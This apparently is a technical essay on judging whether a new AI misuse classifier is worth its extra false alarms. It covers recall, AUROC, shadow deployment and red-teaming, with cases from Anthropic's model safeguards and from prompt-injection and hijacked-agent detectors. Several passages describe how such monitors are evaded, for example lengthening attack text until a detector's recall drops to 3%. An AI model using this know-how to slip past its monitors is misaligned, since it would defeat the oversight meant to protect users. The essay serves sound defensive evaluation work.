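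The July update followed a report in which Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, these misses gave attackers almost nothing new, and weighing the harm of misses against that of false alarms would justify very few extra false alarms to prevent them. Anthropic still added extra false alarms, which makes more sense if the harm of a miss also includes the risk of losing government approval for the whole product.

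According to Anthropic, the biology classifier released in August is better at distinguishing innocent from dual-use questions, and its boundary has moved to allow more requests. The 85% figure doesn't show how much the better classification and the smaller safety margin each contributed.

The 85% reduction suggests how broad the original classifier was. If the new one still caught every harmful or dual-use request that the old one had caught, and users asked similar questions, those requests made up at most 15% of the original fallbacks. If it missed some of them, their share could have been higher. Anthropic published no recall figure that would show whether it did. Its August announcement applied the 85% to all biology-related fallbacks, but its September announcement applied it to innocent questions about elementary biology and medicine.

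Anthropic says Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives, partly because users are now allowed to look for vulnerabilities. This rule change would reduce the number of blocks even if the classifier had not improved, because some requests it was previously supposed to block are now acceptable.

Suppose a classifier blocks 100 requests, of which 40 are for finding vulnerabilities, 30 for writing exploits and 30 for ordinary coding. The operator then changes the rule to allow vulnerability finding and retrains the classifier to pass 20 of the coding requests. Blocks fall by 60%, but only 20 of the 60 removed blocks come from better classification. Under the old rule, false positives fall from 30 to 10, or by 67%. Under the new rule, the 40 blocked vulnerability requests also count as false positives before the change, so the total falls from 70 to 10, or by 86%.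 An operator could separate the effect of the rule change from that of retraining by running both classifiers on the same requests and counting the errors under each rule.

The September evidence on misses came from Anthropic's own tests, two outside organizations and automated testing by the company Gray Swan. In the draft scale Anthropic published in July, "critical" is the highest of five levels of jailbreak severity. If the testers used that scale, finding no critical jailbreaks would not rule out serious ones at lower levels.

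Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) presented the September release as an attempt to address customers' concerns and provide a better model. In November, Help Net Security reported that cybersecurity blocks had fallen by another 60% and biology blocks by 40% with Fable 5.2. Compounding the successive reductions suggests that cyber blocks are now about 16% of their level before Fable 5.1, and biology blocks about 9% of their level at launch. These are rough estimates because Anthropic measured the reductions in different products and units.

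Le Goff, in *Claude Fable 5.2 réduit les faux positifs de 55 %*, points out that the overall 55% reduction in false positives comes from the company's own early tests and doesn't give the chance that a particular request will pass. In an independent evaluation, a request for a plan to make an application more secure still led to a fallback, although Anthropic says it wants to allow this kind of defensive work.

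Access for professionals has grown more slowly. In June, only selected partners could use Mythos 5. By September, Anthropic had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, but Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organizations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work to apply to the expanded programs. Researchers whose requests fall under the restrictions depend on the weaker models until they are accepted.

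Google's published approach makes the trade-off easier to examine because Kramár and colleagues give miss rates and false-positive rates for the same probe under two sets of weights. A reader who disagrees with the weights can work out the effect of changing them. However, the figures come from test sets, and the published threshold may not be the one Google uses in Gemini. Anthropic's figures describe what happened in its products, but they mostly count blocks, so a reader can't make the same comparison.

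## How to show that a recall gain is worth its false positives

When a developer reports that a new classifier catches more harmful requests, an operator also needs to know how many more innocent requests it flags, and whether that increase is small enough to accept. A test can answer both questions if it follows these steps in order:

1. State the smallest useful gain in recall and the largest acceptable rise in the false-positive rate.
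2. Set each classifier's threshold on data that the test does not use.
3. Run the old and new classifiers on the same test requests.
4. Compare their recall at the same low false-positive rate.
5. Convert the results to precision at several plausible prevalences.
6. Run the new classifier on live traffic without acting on its flags.

The order matters because someone who has already seen the results can pick a limit, threshold or measure that favors the new classifier.

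### Setting the limits in advance

The limits depend on how bad each kind of error is. As in the cost rule, let p be the prevalence, A the cost of a false alarm and B the cost of a miss. If the new classifier raises recall by ΔR and the false-positive rate by ΔF, it saves pΔR × B per request in misses and adds (1 − p)ΔF × A in false alarms. The change is worthwhile if the saving is larger:

ΔF < p / (1 − p) × ΔR × B / A

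If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, a 10-point gain in recall justifies a rise of up to 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate. If only 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, the same gain justifies a rise of up to 0.01 points. Operators rarely know the prevalence this well, so a cautious operator would use the lowest plausible value.

Statisticians call the largest acceptable loss a non-inferiority margin. Medical researchers use one to check, for example, that a cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one. A new classifier passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for the rise in its false-positive rate is below the margin.

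Two methods that match within a margin on one measure may still differ on another. David and Fomin tested whether their suffix gave the same AUROC, to within 2 points, with the meaningless labels A and B as with the real labels. It did on Llama and Gemma. But the real labels gave better recall at a 1% false-positive rate, so a developer who relied on the AUROC test could have chosen the suffix with lower recall.

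### What the common measures hide

| Measure | What it summarizes | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of verdicts that are correct | Almost all misses, if harmful requests are rare |
| F1 | Precision and recall at one threshold | How many flags would be wrong at a lower prevalence |
| AUROC | Ranking over all thresholds | Low recall at the few thresholds an operator could use |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Average precision over all levels of recall | Results at the chosen threshold, and losses for groups with few harmful requests |
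| Log-scaled AUROC | Average recall over a range of low false-positive rates | A loss at one rate that a gain at another cancels out |
| Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at one threshold | Results at stricter thresholds, and low precision |

In the million-request example, accuracy is 99.85% at the stricter threshold and 98.98% at the looser one. Flagging nothing gives 99.90%, so an operator who maximized accuracy would switch the classifier off.

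F1 has a similar problem on balanced tests. Flagging everything gives a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.667. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict unethical actions from an AI agent's early steps. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, scored exactly 0.667 in all five subject areas, higher than GPT-4o's average of 0.613.

F1 measured on a balanced test can also rank monitors in the wrong order. Gemma 3 27B had an F1 of 0.839 on the balanced test, and GPT-5.4 had 0.815. At a prevalence of 8%, which the paper takes from studies of real chatbot queries, Gemma's precision was only 35% and GPT-5.4's was 100%. GPT-5.4 missed more cases (31% against 14%), but its F1 at that prevalence would be about 0.82, compared with 0.50 for Gemma.

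*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports several cases in which AUROC was a poor guide to recall. A safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. Two ways of training a simple probe had nearly equal average AUROCs, 0.982 and 0.975, but recalls of 80% and 71%. The largest gap was between two probes used on the chat version of Gemma 3. The probe trained on that version had an AUROC of 0.979 and a recall of 75.1%, while the probe trained on the base version had an AUROC of 0.922 and a recall of 17.5%.

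Recall at a 1% false-positive rate is more informative, but that rate is still too high for most operators when misuse is rare. The measured recall is also noisy in small tests because, with 1,000 innocent prompts, the ten that score highest determine the threshold.

Half of the log-scaled AUROC that He and colleagues used comes from false-positive rates between 1% and 10%. A classifier that gained 10 points of recall at every rate in that range and lost 10 points at every lower rate would keep the same score, but it would be worse for most operators.

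A composite score can leave out a type of error. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* describes BELLS, a benchmark that researchers at CeSIA ran in early 2025. Its score gave 50% of the weight to false positives on plainly worded innocent prompts and 25% each to recall on plain and disguised harmful ones. It excluded borderline prompts and innocent prompts in adversarial wording because their labels were less clear. As a result, the score did not penalize some commercial detectors for flagging anything inside a known attack template, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe.

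### Is precision-recall area better for rare events?

Many researchers say the area under the precision-recall curve is a better measure than AUROC when one class is rare. They argue that false alarms can then far outnumber correct flags, which lowers precision but doesn't change the ROC curve.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject this as a general rule. They rewrite both areas as averages over the harmful cases. For each harmful case, set the threshold at its score and find the false-positive rate F and the flag rate:

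AUROC = 1 − average of F

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (F / flag rate)

The area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve both penalize false positives, but the second divides each penalty by the flag rate. False positives at high scores therefore count for more, because the flag rate is low there. The rarity of harmful intent isn't enough to justify that weighting.

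Suppose a test has 1,000 requests, and the two harmful ones rank 2nd and 101st. Moving either one up one place raises AUROC by 0.0005. Moving the 2nd-ranked request to 1st raises the precision-recall area from 0.26 to 0.51, while moving the 101st-ranked request to 100th raises it by only 0.0001.

McDermott and colleagues recommend AUROC when nobody yet knows how people will use a classifier, or when misses are very harmful, because the operator would then choose a low threshold. They recommend the area under the precision-recall curve when false positives are much worse than misses and fairness between groups is not a concern. They found 424 papers that repeated the general claim, 167 of them without a citation. Some of the confusion comes from treating a curve and its area as the same thing. A precision-recall curve can be very useful to an operator even if its area is a poor way to choose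 between classifiers.

The area under the precision-recall curve can unfairly favor groups in which the target is more common. In simulations with two groups, one with 5% prevalence and the other with 1%, choosing changes by this area mostly helped the higher-prevalence group. In the more realistic version, ranking within the lower-prevalence group got worse. Results on four real datasets were mixed, but the effect was clearer where prevalence differed more. A developer who chose a harmful-intent classifier this way might improve detection in a subject area with many attacks and neglect one with few.

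The advice about serious misses suits the first stage of a cascade, which can use a low threshold. It is less suited to a classifier that refuses requests directly. Misses may be just as serious there, but the limit on false positives forces the operator to use a high threshold, and the precision-recall area gives most of its weight to performance at high thresholds. If the operator already knows the acceptable false-positive rate, recall at that rate is more useful than either area.

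### High AUROC, mostly false alerts

A hijacked agent is an AI agent that has followed malicious instructions hidden in something it read, such as an email. Detecting one differs from judging a user's intent, but attacks are also likely to be rare. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, by Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, examined eleven evaluations published by September 2026. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. None of the evaluations varied that share, and six did not test on data from a second source.

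Abbasi and colleagues then tested their own detectors on AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions. One detector combined the names of the tools an agent used with features of its behavior, such as the number of steps. It had an AUROC of 0.879 and, at a threshold set on training data, a recall of 77% and a false-positive rate of 19%. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every correct one.

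Precision also depended on which innocent sessions were used. The detector flagged 11.8% of ordinary sessions and 38.7% of hard negatives, so at the same 2% attack rate its precision was 0.117 when the innocent sessions were all ordinary and 0.039 when they were all hard negatives.

These figures also illustrate the right way to do the fifth step, which is to keep every attack and apply the precision formula. Removing attacks until they make up only 2% of the sessions would estimate the same precision, but with more noise because it discards data. When an earlier version of the study removed attacks, its confidence interval for average precision was about 2.5 times as wide.

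One detector also did poorly on unfamiliar tools. It read the sequence of tools and had an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.830 for a detector that ignored tool names. When the researchers hid all the tool names, the first detector's AUROC fell to 0.674 and the second's stayed the same. A developer who tested only with familiar tools would have chosen the detector that was worse on new ones. Hiding some tool names at random during training mostly prevented the drop, without lowering the score on the ordinary test.

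All the detectors trained on AgentDrift performed about as well as guessing on a second benchmark, AgentDojo, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The same designs reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on AgentDojo, so the benchmark itself was not too hard. A detector that only counted words and short phrases did best within each benchmark, but it had learned the fixed wording that each benchmark's creators used. For example, the number "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's ordinary training sessions and fewer than 5% of the attacked ones.

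A language model that judged whether each action served the user's request did transfer. With Llama 3.3 70B, it had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo, but its precision at a 2% attack rate would be only 9.6%. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, precision at that rate would be 32% on AgentDojo and 5% on AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues had registered a prediction that the upper end of the interval for precision would be below 50% on both benchmarks. The prediction was correct for Llama but wrong for Claude, whose interval on AgentDojo reached 59%. They say that most of their other analyses were not planned in advance in this way.

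### Leaving out a whole dataset

Testers often split each dataset into a training part and a test part, so a classifier can do well by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much this inflates results for malicious-prompt classifiers. Fomin collected 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, trained a probe on all but one dataset, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

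A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 with ordinary splits and 0.912 on datasets left out of training. The chance that an innocent prompt outranks a harmful one therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four models, the AUROC gap between the two tests was 8.0 to 16.5 points.

One reason is that several datasets contained only malicious prompts or only innocent ones, so recognizing the dataset was enough to label the prompt. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the model's internal states 89% of the time. But a large gap also appeared in datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, and reweighting the examples and several other standard remedies did not close it.

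Part of the gap may come from combining scores across left-out datasets, since each is scored by a differently trained probe and the scores may not be on quite the same scale. This can't explain the whole gap, because accuracy within individual datasets also fell, by 1 to 25 points. Some later work reports both kinds of test. *Latent Undertow* (2026), a study of how typos affect probes, reports an AUROC of 99.80% on ordinary splits of 29 datasets and also tests on left-out datasets.

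Even a new dataset can contain an unintended clue to which prompts are harmful. Llorente-Saguer noticed that harmful prompts in AdvBench always end with a period, while harmless ones in Alpaca usually don't. A classifier using only the final punctuation could have separated them almost perfectly, so he removed that punctuation before testing.

### A test that gave away the answers

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, audited CASCADE, their own system for finding malicious instructions in text sent to AI tools. On 5,000 test records, CASCADE had 94.77% recall and an 11.70% false-positive rate.

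Almost two thirds of the records consisted of a fixed introduction followed by other text, nearly always a copy of another record. Four of the five introductions were used only for malicious text, and the fifth only for innocent text. A rule that checked only the introduction would catch 72.84% of the malicious records with no false positives, compared with 61.05% recall for a separate rule engine with 93 patterns.

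The audit then kept only the 1,255 distinct texts without an introduction. Recall fell to 85.84% and the false-positive rate rose to 21.13%. The ratio of recall to false-positive rate, which determines precision at any given prevalence, fell by half, from 8.1 to 4.1. These figures may still be too favorable, because the developers used these texts during development and had no separate data for setting thresholds.

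The original figures also counted every request sent to human reviewers as flagged. If only blocked requests count, recall was 0.80% and the false-positive rate was 1.51%. The system sent 68.5% of all requests to human reviewers, which neither pair of figures shows. A report on a cascade should therefore specify whether a "flag" means escalation or refusal, and give the share of traffic that ends in each.

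### How many requests a test needs

A test with no false alarms in 3,000 innocent requests shows with 95% confidence only that the false-positive rate is below about 0.1%, because a classifier with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of flagging none of them. At one million requests a day, a 0.1% rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms a day. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, a test would need about 30,000 innocent requests without a false alarm.

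Comparing two low rates takes even more data. In every row of the next table, the false-positive rate rises from 0.10% to 0.12%. The first two rows use separate samples for the old and new classifiers, and the last two use the same requests for both.

| Innocent requests per classifier | False alarms, old and new | False alarms in common | 95% interval for the rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
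| 50,000, separate samples | 50 and 60 | Does not apply | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| 1,000,000, separate samples | 1,000 and 1,200 | Does not apply | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 50,000, same requests | 50 and 60 | 48 | 0.005 to 0.035 |
| 50,000, same requests | 50 and 60 | 20 | −0.01 to 0.05 |

With separate samples of 50,000 innocent requests, the measured rise in false positives could easily be due to chance, but the true rise could also be three times as large. With a million requests per classifier, the rise is clearly real. A test with separate samples would need about 430,000 innocent requests per classifier to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size.

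Using the same requests removes the noise that comes from one sample being harder than the other. McNemar's test does this by counting only the requests on which the classifiers disagree. If b requests are false alarms only for the new classifier and c only for the old one, the usual form of the test calculates:

(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

Values above 3.84 are statistically significant at the 5% level. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used this test to compare CASCADE with the separate rule engine. CASCADE added 143 false positives and removed 57, which gives a value of 36.1, so the increase was very unlikely to be due to chance. The third row of the table has only 12 new false positives and 2 that disappeared, so an exact version of the test is better. It gives a p-value of about 0.01.

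A significance test doesn't show whether the rise in false positives is acceptable. With a margin of 0.05 points, the new classifier passes in the second and third rows, even though its false-positive rate is clearly higher. It fails in the first row, where the rise isn't significant, because the test was too small to rule out a much larger rise. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore not a good reason to install a classifier.

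These calculations treat requests as independent, but one user may send hundreds of similar ones. CASCADE's 5,000 records came from at most 1,286 unrelated texts. Treating the records as independent gave an interval of 10.2% to 13.4% for its false-positive rate. Resampling whole groups of related texts widened the interval to 9.6% to 13.9%. A tester could resample live traffic by user in the same way.

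Even when both classifiers run on the same requests, the comparison can be unfair if either system changes as it runs. CASCADE adjusted its thresholds during a warm-up period, so it blocked some texts early in the test but later only referred identical copies to a reviewer. A fair comparison would start both systems from the same state and give them the requests in the same order.

### Results by topic and user group

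The overall false positive rate can stay the same while the rate for a small group changes a lot. In a hypothetical set of 100,000 innocent requests, 1,000 come from biologists. The old classifier wrongly flags 5 of the biologists' requests and 95 of the others. The new one wrongly flags 30 of the biologists' requests and 70 of the others. The overall rate is 0.1% for both classifiers, but the biologists' rate rises from 0.5% to 3%.

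Operators should choose the groups before the test and set a margin for each. Small groups need extra test requests, because no false alarms in 300 requests shows only that the rate is below about 1%. If 20 independent groups are each tested at a 5% significance level and none has changed, there is still a 64% chance that at least one will seem to have changed. Abbasi and colleagues guarded against this with Holm's correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more comparisons. It compares the smallest of k p-values with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

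### Live traffic without acting on the flags

A shadow deployment, like the month-long one that Cunningham and colleagues ran, shows how often a classifier flags requests from real users, which may differ from those in any test set.

It can also show whether to switch classifiers without measuring total recall. Suppose both classifiers score the same million live requests. Reviewers don't need to read the requests that both flag, because switching would change nothing for them. They read the other flagged requests:

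| Flagged by | Requests | Harmful | Innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier only | 163 | 30 | 133 |
| New classifier only | 400 | 90 | 310 |
| Net change from switching | +237 | +60 | +177 |

The new classifier catches 60 more harmful requests and adds 177 false alarms, or about three for each extra catch. Switching is worthwhile if a miss is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

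If the old classifier blocks a request during a shadow deployment, the conversation may end before the new classifier sees what the user would have written next. Users also can't react to the new classifier's flags, which have no effect, so the test can't show how innocent users or attackers would reword their requests.

The comparison depends on correct labels too. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules. A language model labels a daily sample, and the labels never trigger any action against content or users. If the labeler has recall r and false-positive rate f, and the true prevalence is p, the measured prevalence is:

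measured prevalence = rp + f(1 − p)

Suppose 100 of 100,000 requests are harmful, and a labeler has 90% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate. It labels 90 harmful requests and about 100 innocent ones as harmful. A classifier with a true recall of 80% would catch 72 of the 90. If it correctly passed all the mislabeled innocent requests, its measured recall would be 72 out of 190, or 38%.

Operators can solve the equation for p to correct the prevalence:

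p = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

This works only if they know f very precisely. If f is really 0.15% but the operator uses 0.1%, the corrected prevalence in the example is about 56% too high. Finding ten errors when checking the labeler on 10,000 innocent requests would be compatible with any f from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Pinterest also has people check a random part of the sample. For a much smaller set of flagged requests, it may be more practical to have experts review each one several times.

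### Finding what the classifier missed

To estimate recall on live traffic, reviewers have to look for harmful requests among those the classifier did not flag. Suppose it flags 1,500 of a million requests, and reviewers find that 480 of those are harmful. They then read 10,000 random unflagged requests and find 5 more. Each request in the sample stands for about 100 unflagged requests, so the classifier missed an estimated 500 harmful requests and its recall is about 49%. But with only 5 cases, the 95% interval for recall runs from about 29% to 75%.

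Reviewers can find more misses by sampling suspicious requests more often. Each harmful request they find then counts 1/π times, where π was its chance of being in the sample:

estimated recall = sum of 1/π for flagged harmful requests / sum of 1/π for all harmful requests

Dobi and colleagues sample content in a similar way, using the number of views and a risk score. This raised the share of rule-breaking items in their samples by 6 to 11 times, depending on the policy. Items with low risk scores still have some chance of selection, so the estimate doesn't rely on the risk score being right. In a simulation, giving the score moderate influence narrowed the confidence interval by 46%, but too much influence widened it again.

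This kind of sampling is less helpful for attacks that look innocent. Suppose the reviewers instead read 5,000 of the 20,000 most suspicious unflagged requests and 5,000 of the other 978,500. They find 100 harmful requests in the first group, which implies 400 misses there, and none in the second. Recall would be 55% if the second group contained no harmful requests. But finding none in 5,000 is compatible with up to about 590 in the whole group, which would lower recall to 33%. Using a different detector to choose the sample may help, because that detector may pick out attacks that the classifier misses.

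### Testing with attackers who adapt

All of these tests use requests that people wrote without seeing how the new classifier responds. Fomin treats testing on new datasets and testing with adaptive attackers as complementary, because the first measures how a classifier handles unfamiliar data and the second measures how it handles someone trying to defeat it.

Abbasi and colleagues reduced their combined detector's recall from 77% to 3% just by making the attackers' text longer. They didn't check whether the longer attacks would still work on an agent. Only one of the eleven evaluations they examined included attackers who adapted.

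Red-teamers, people paid to attack a system, should therefore test both the old and new classifiers after the thresholds are fixed. They need the same time, rewards and target questions for each, since differences in these made it hard to compare the four systems that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The results should include how long the red-teamers took to find each attack. Red-teaming can't replace measuring recall on live traffic, because red-teamers don't choose attacks in the same proportions as real users. If developers then change the classifier to stop the attacks, they need to measure its false positives again.

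### An upgrade that passes on AUROC and fails the protocol

A developer retrains the classifier from the million-request example on more harmful requests. The mean score for harmful requests falls from 3 to 2.9, and the standard deviation falls from 1 to 0.5. Scores for innocent requests still have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. AUROC rises from 0.983 to 0.995, and recall at a 1% false-positive rate rises from 75% to 87%. The developer recommends the upgrade.

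The operator plans to run the classifier at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Before testing, it decides that recall must rise by at least 5 percentage points and that the false-positive rate may rise by at most 0.02 points overall and 0.2 points for security professionals. It sets both classifiers' thresholds on separate data, then runs them on 1,000 harmful and 200,000 innocent requests, of which 10,000 come from security professionals.

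| Measure | Old | New | Change, with 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 46.4% | 35.2% | −11.2 points (−14.0 to −8.4) | Fails |
| False-positive rate, all users | 0.100% | 0.105% | +0.005 points (−0.005 to 0.015) | Passes |
| False-positive rate, security professionals | 0.6% | 1.1% | +0.5 points (0.3 to 0.7) | Fails |

The new version is worse at every prevalence:

| Prevalence | Old precision | New precision |
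|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 77% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 32% | 25% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 3% |

Retraining raised the lowest scores of harmful requests, so fewer innocent requests score above them and AUROC improves. But it also lowered the highest scores of harmful requests, and only those are above the operator's threshold. The operator could lower the threshold until recall was 5 points above the old level, but the false-positive rate would then be about 0.2%, twice what it had planned for. The operator therefore keeps the old classifier and doesn't run a shadow deployment.
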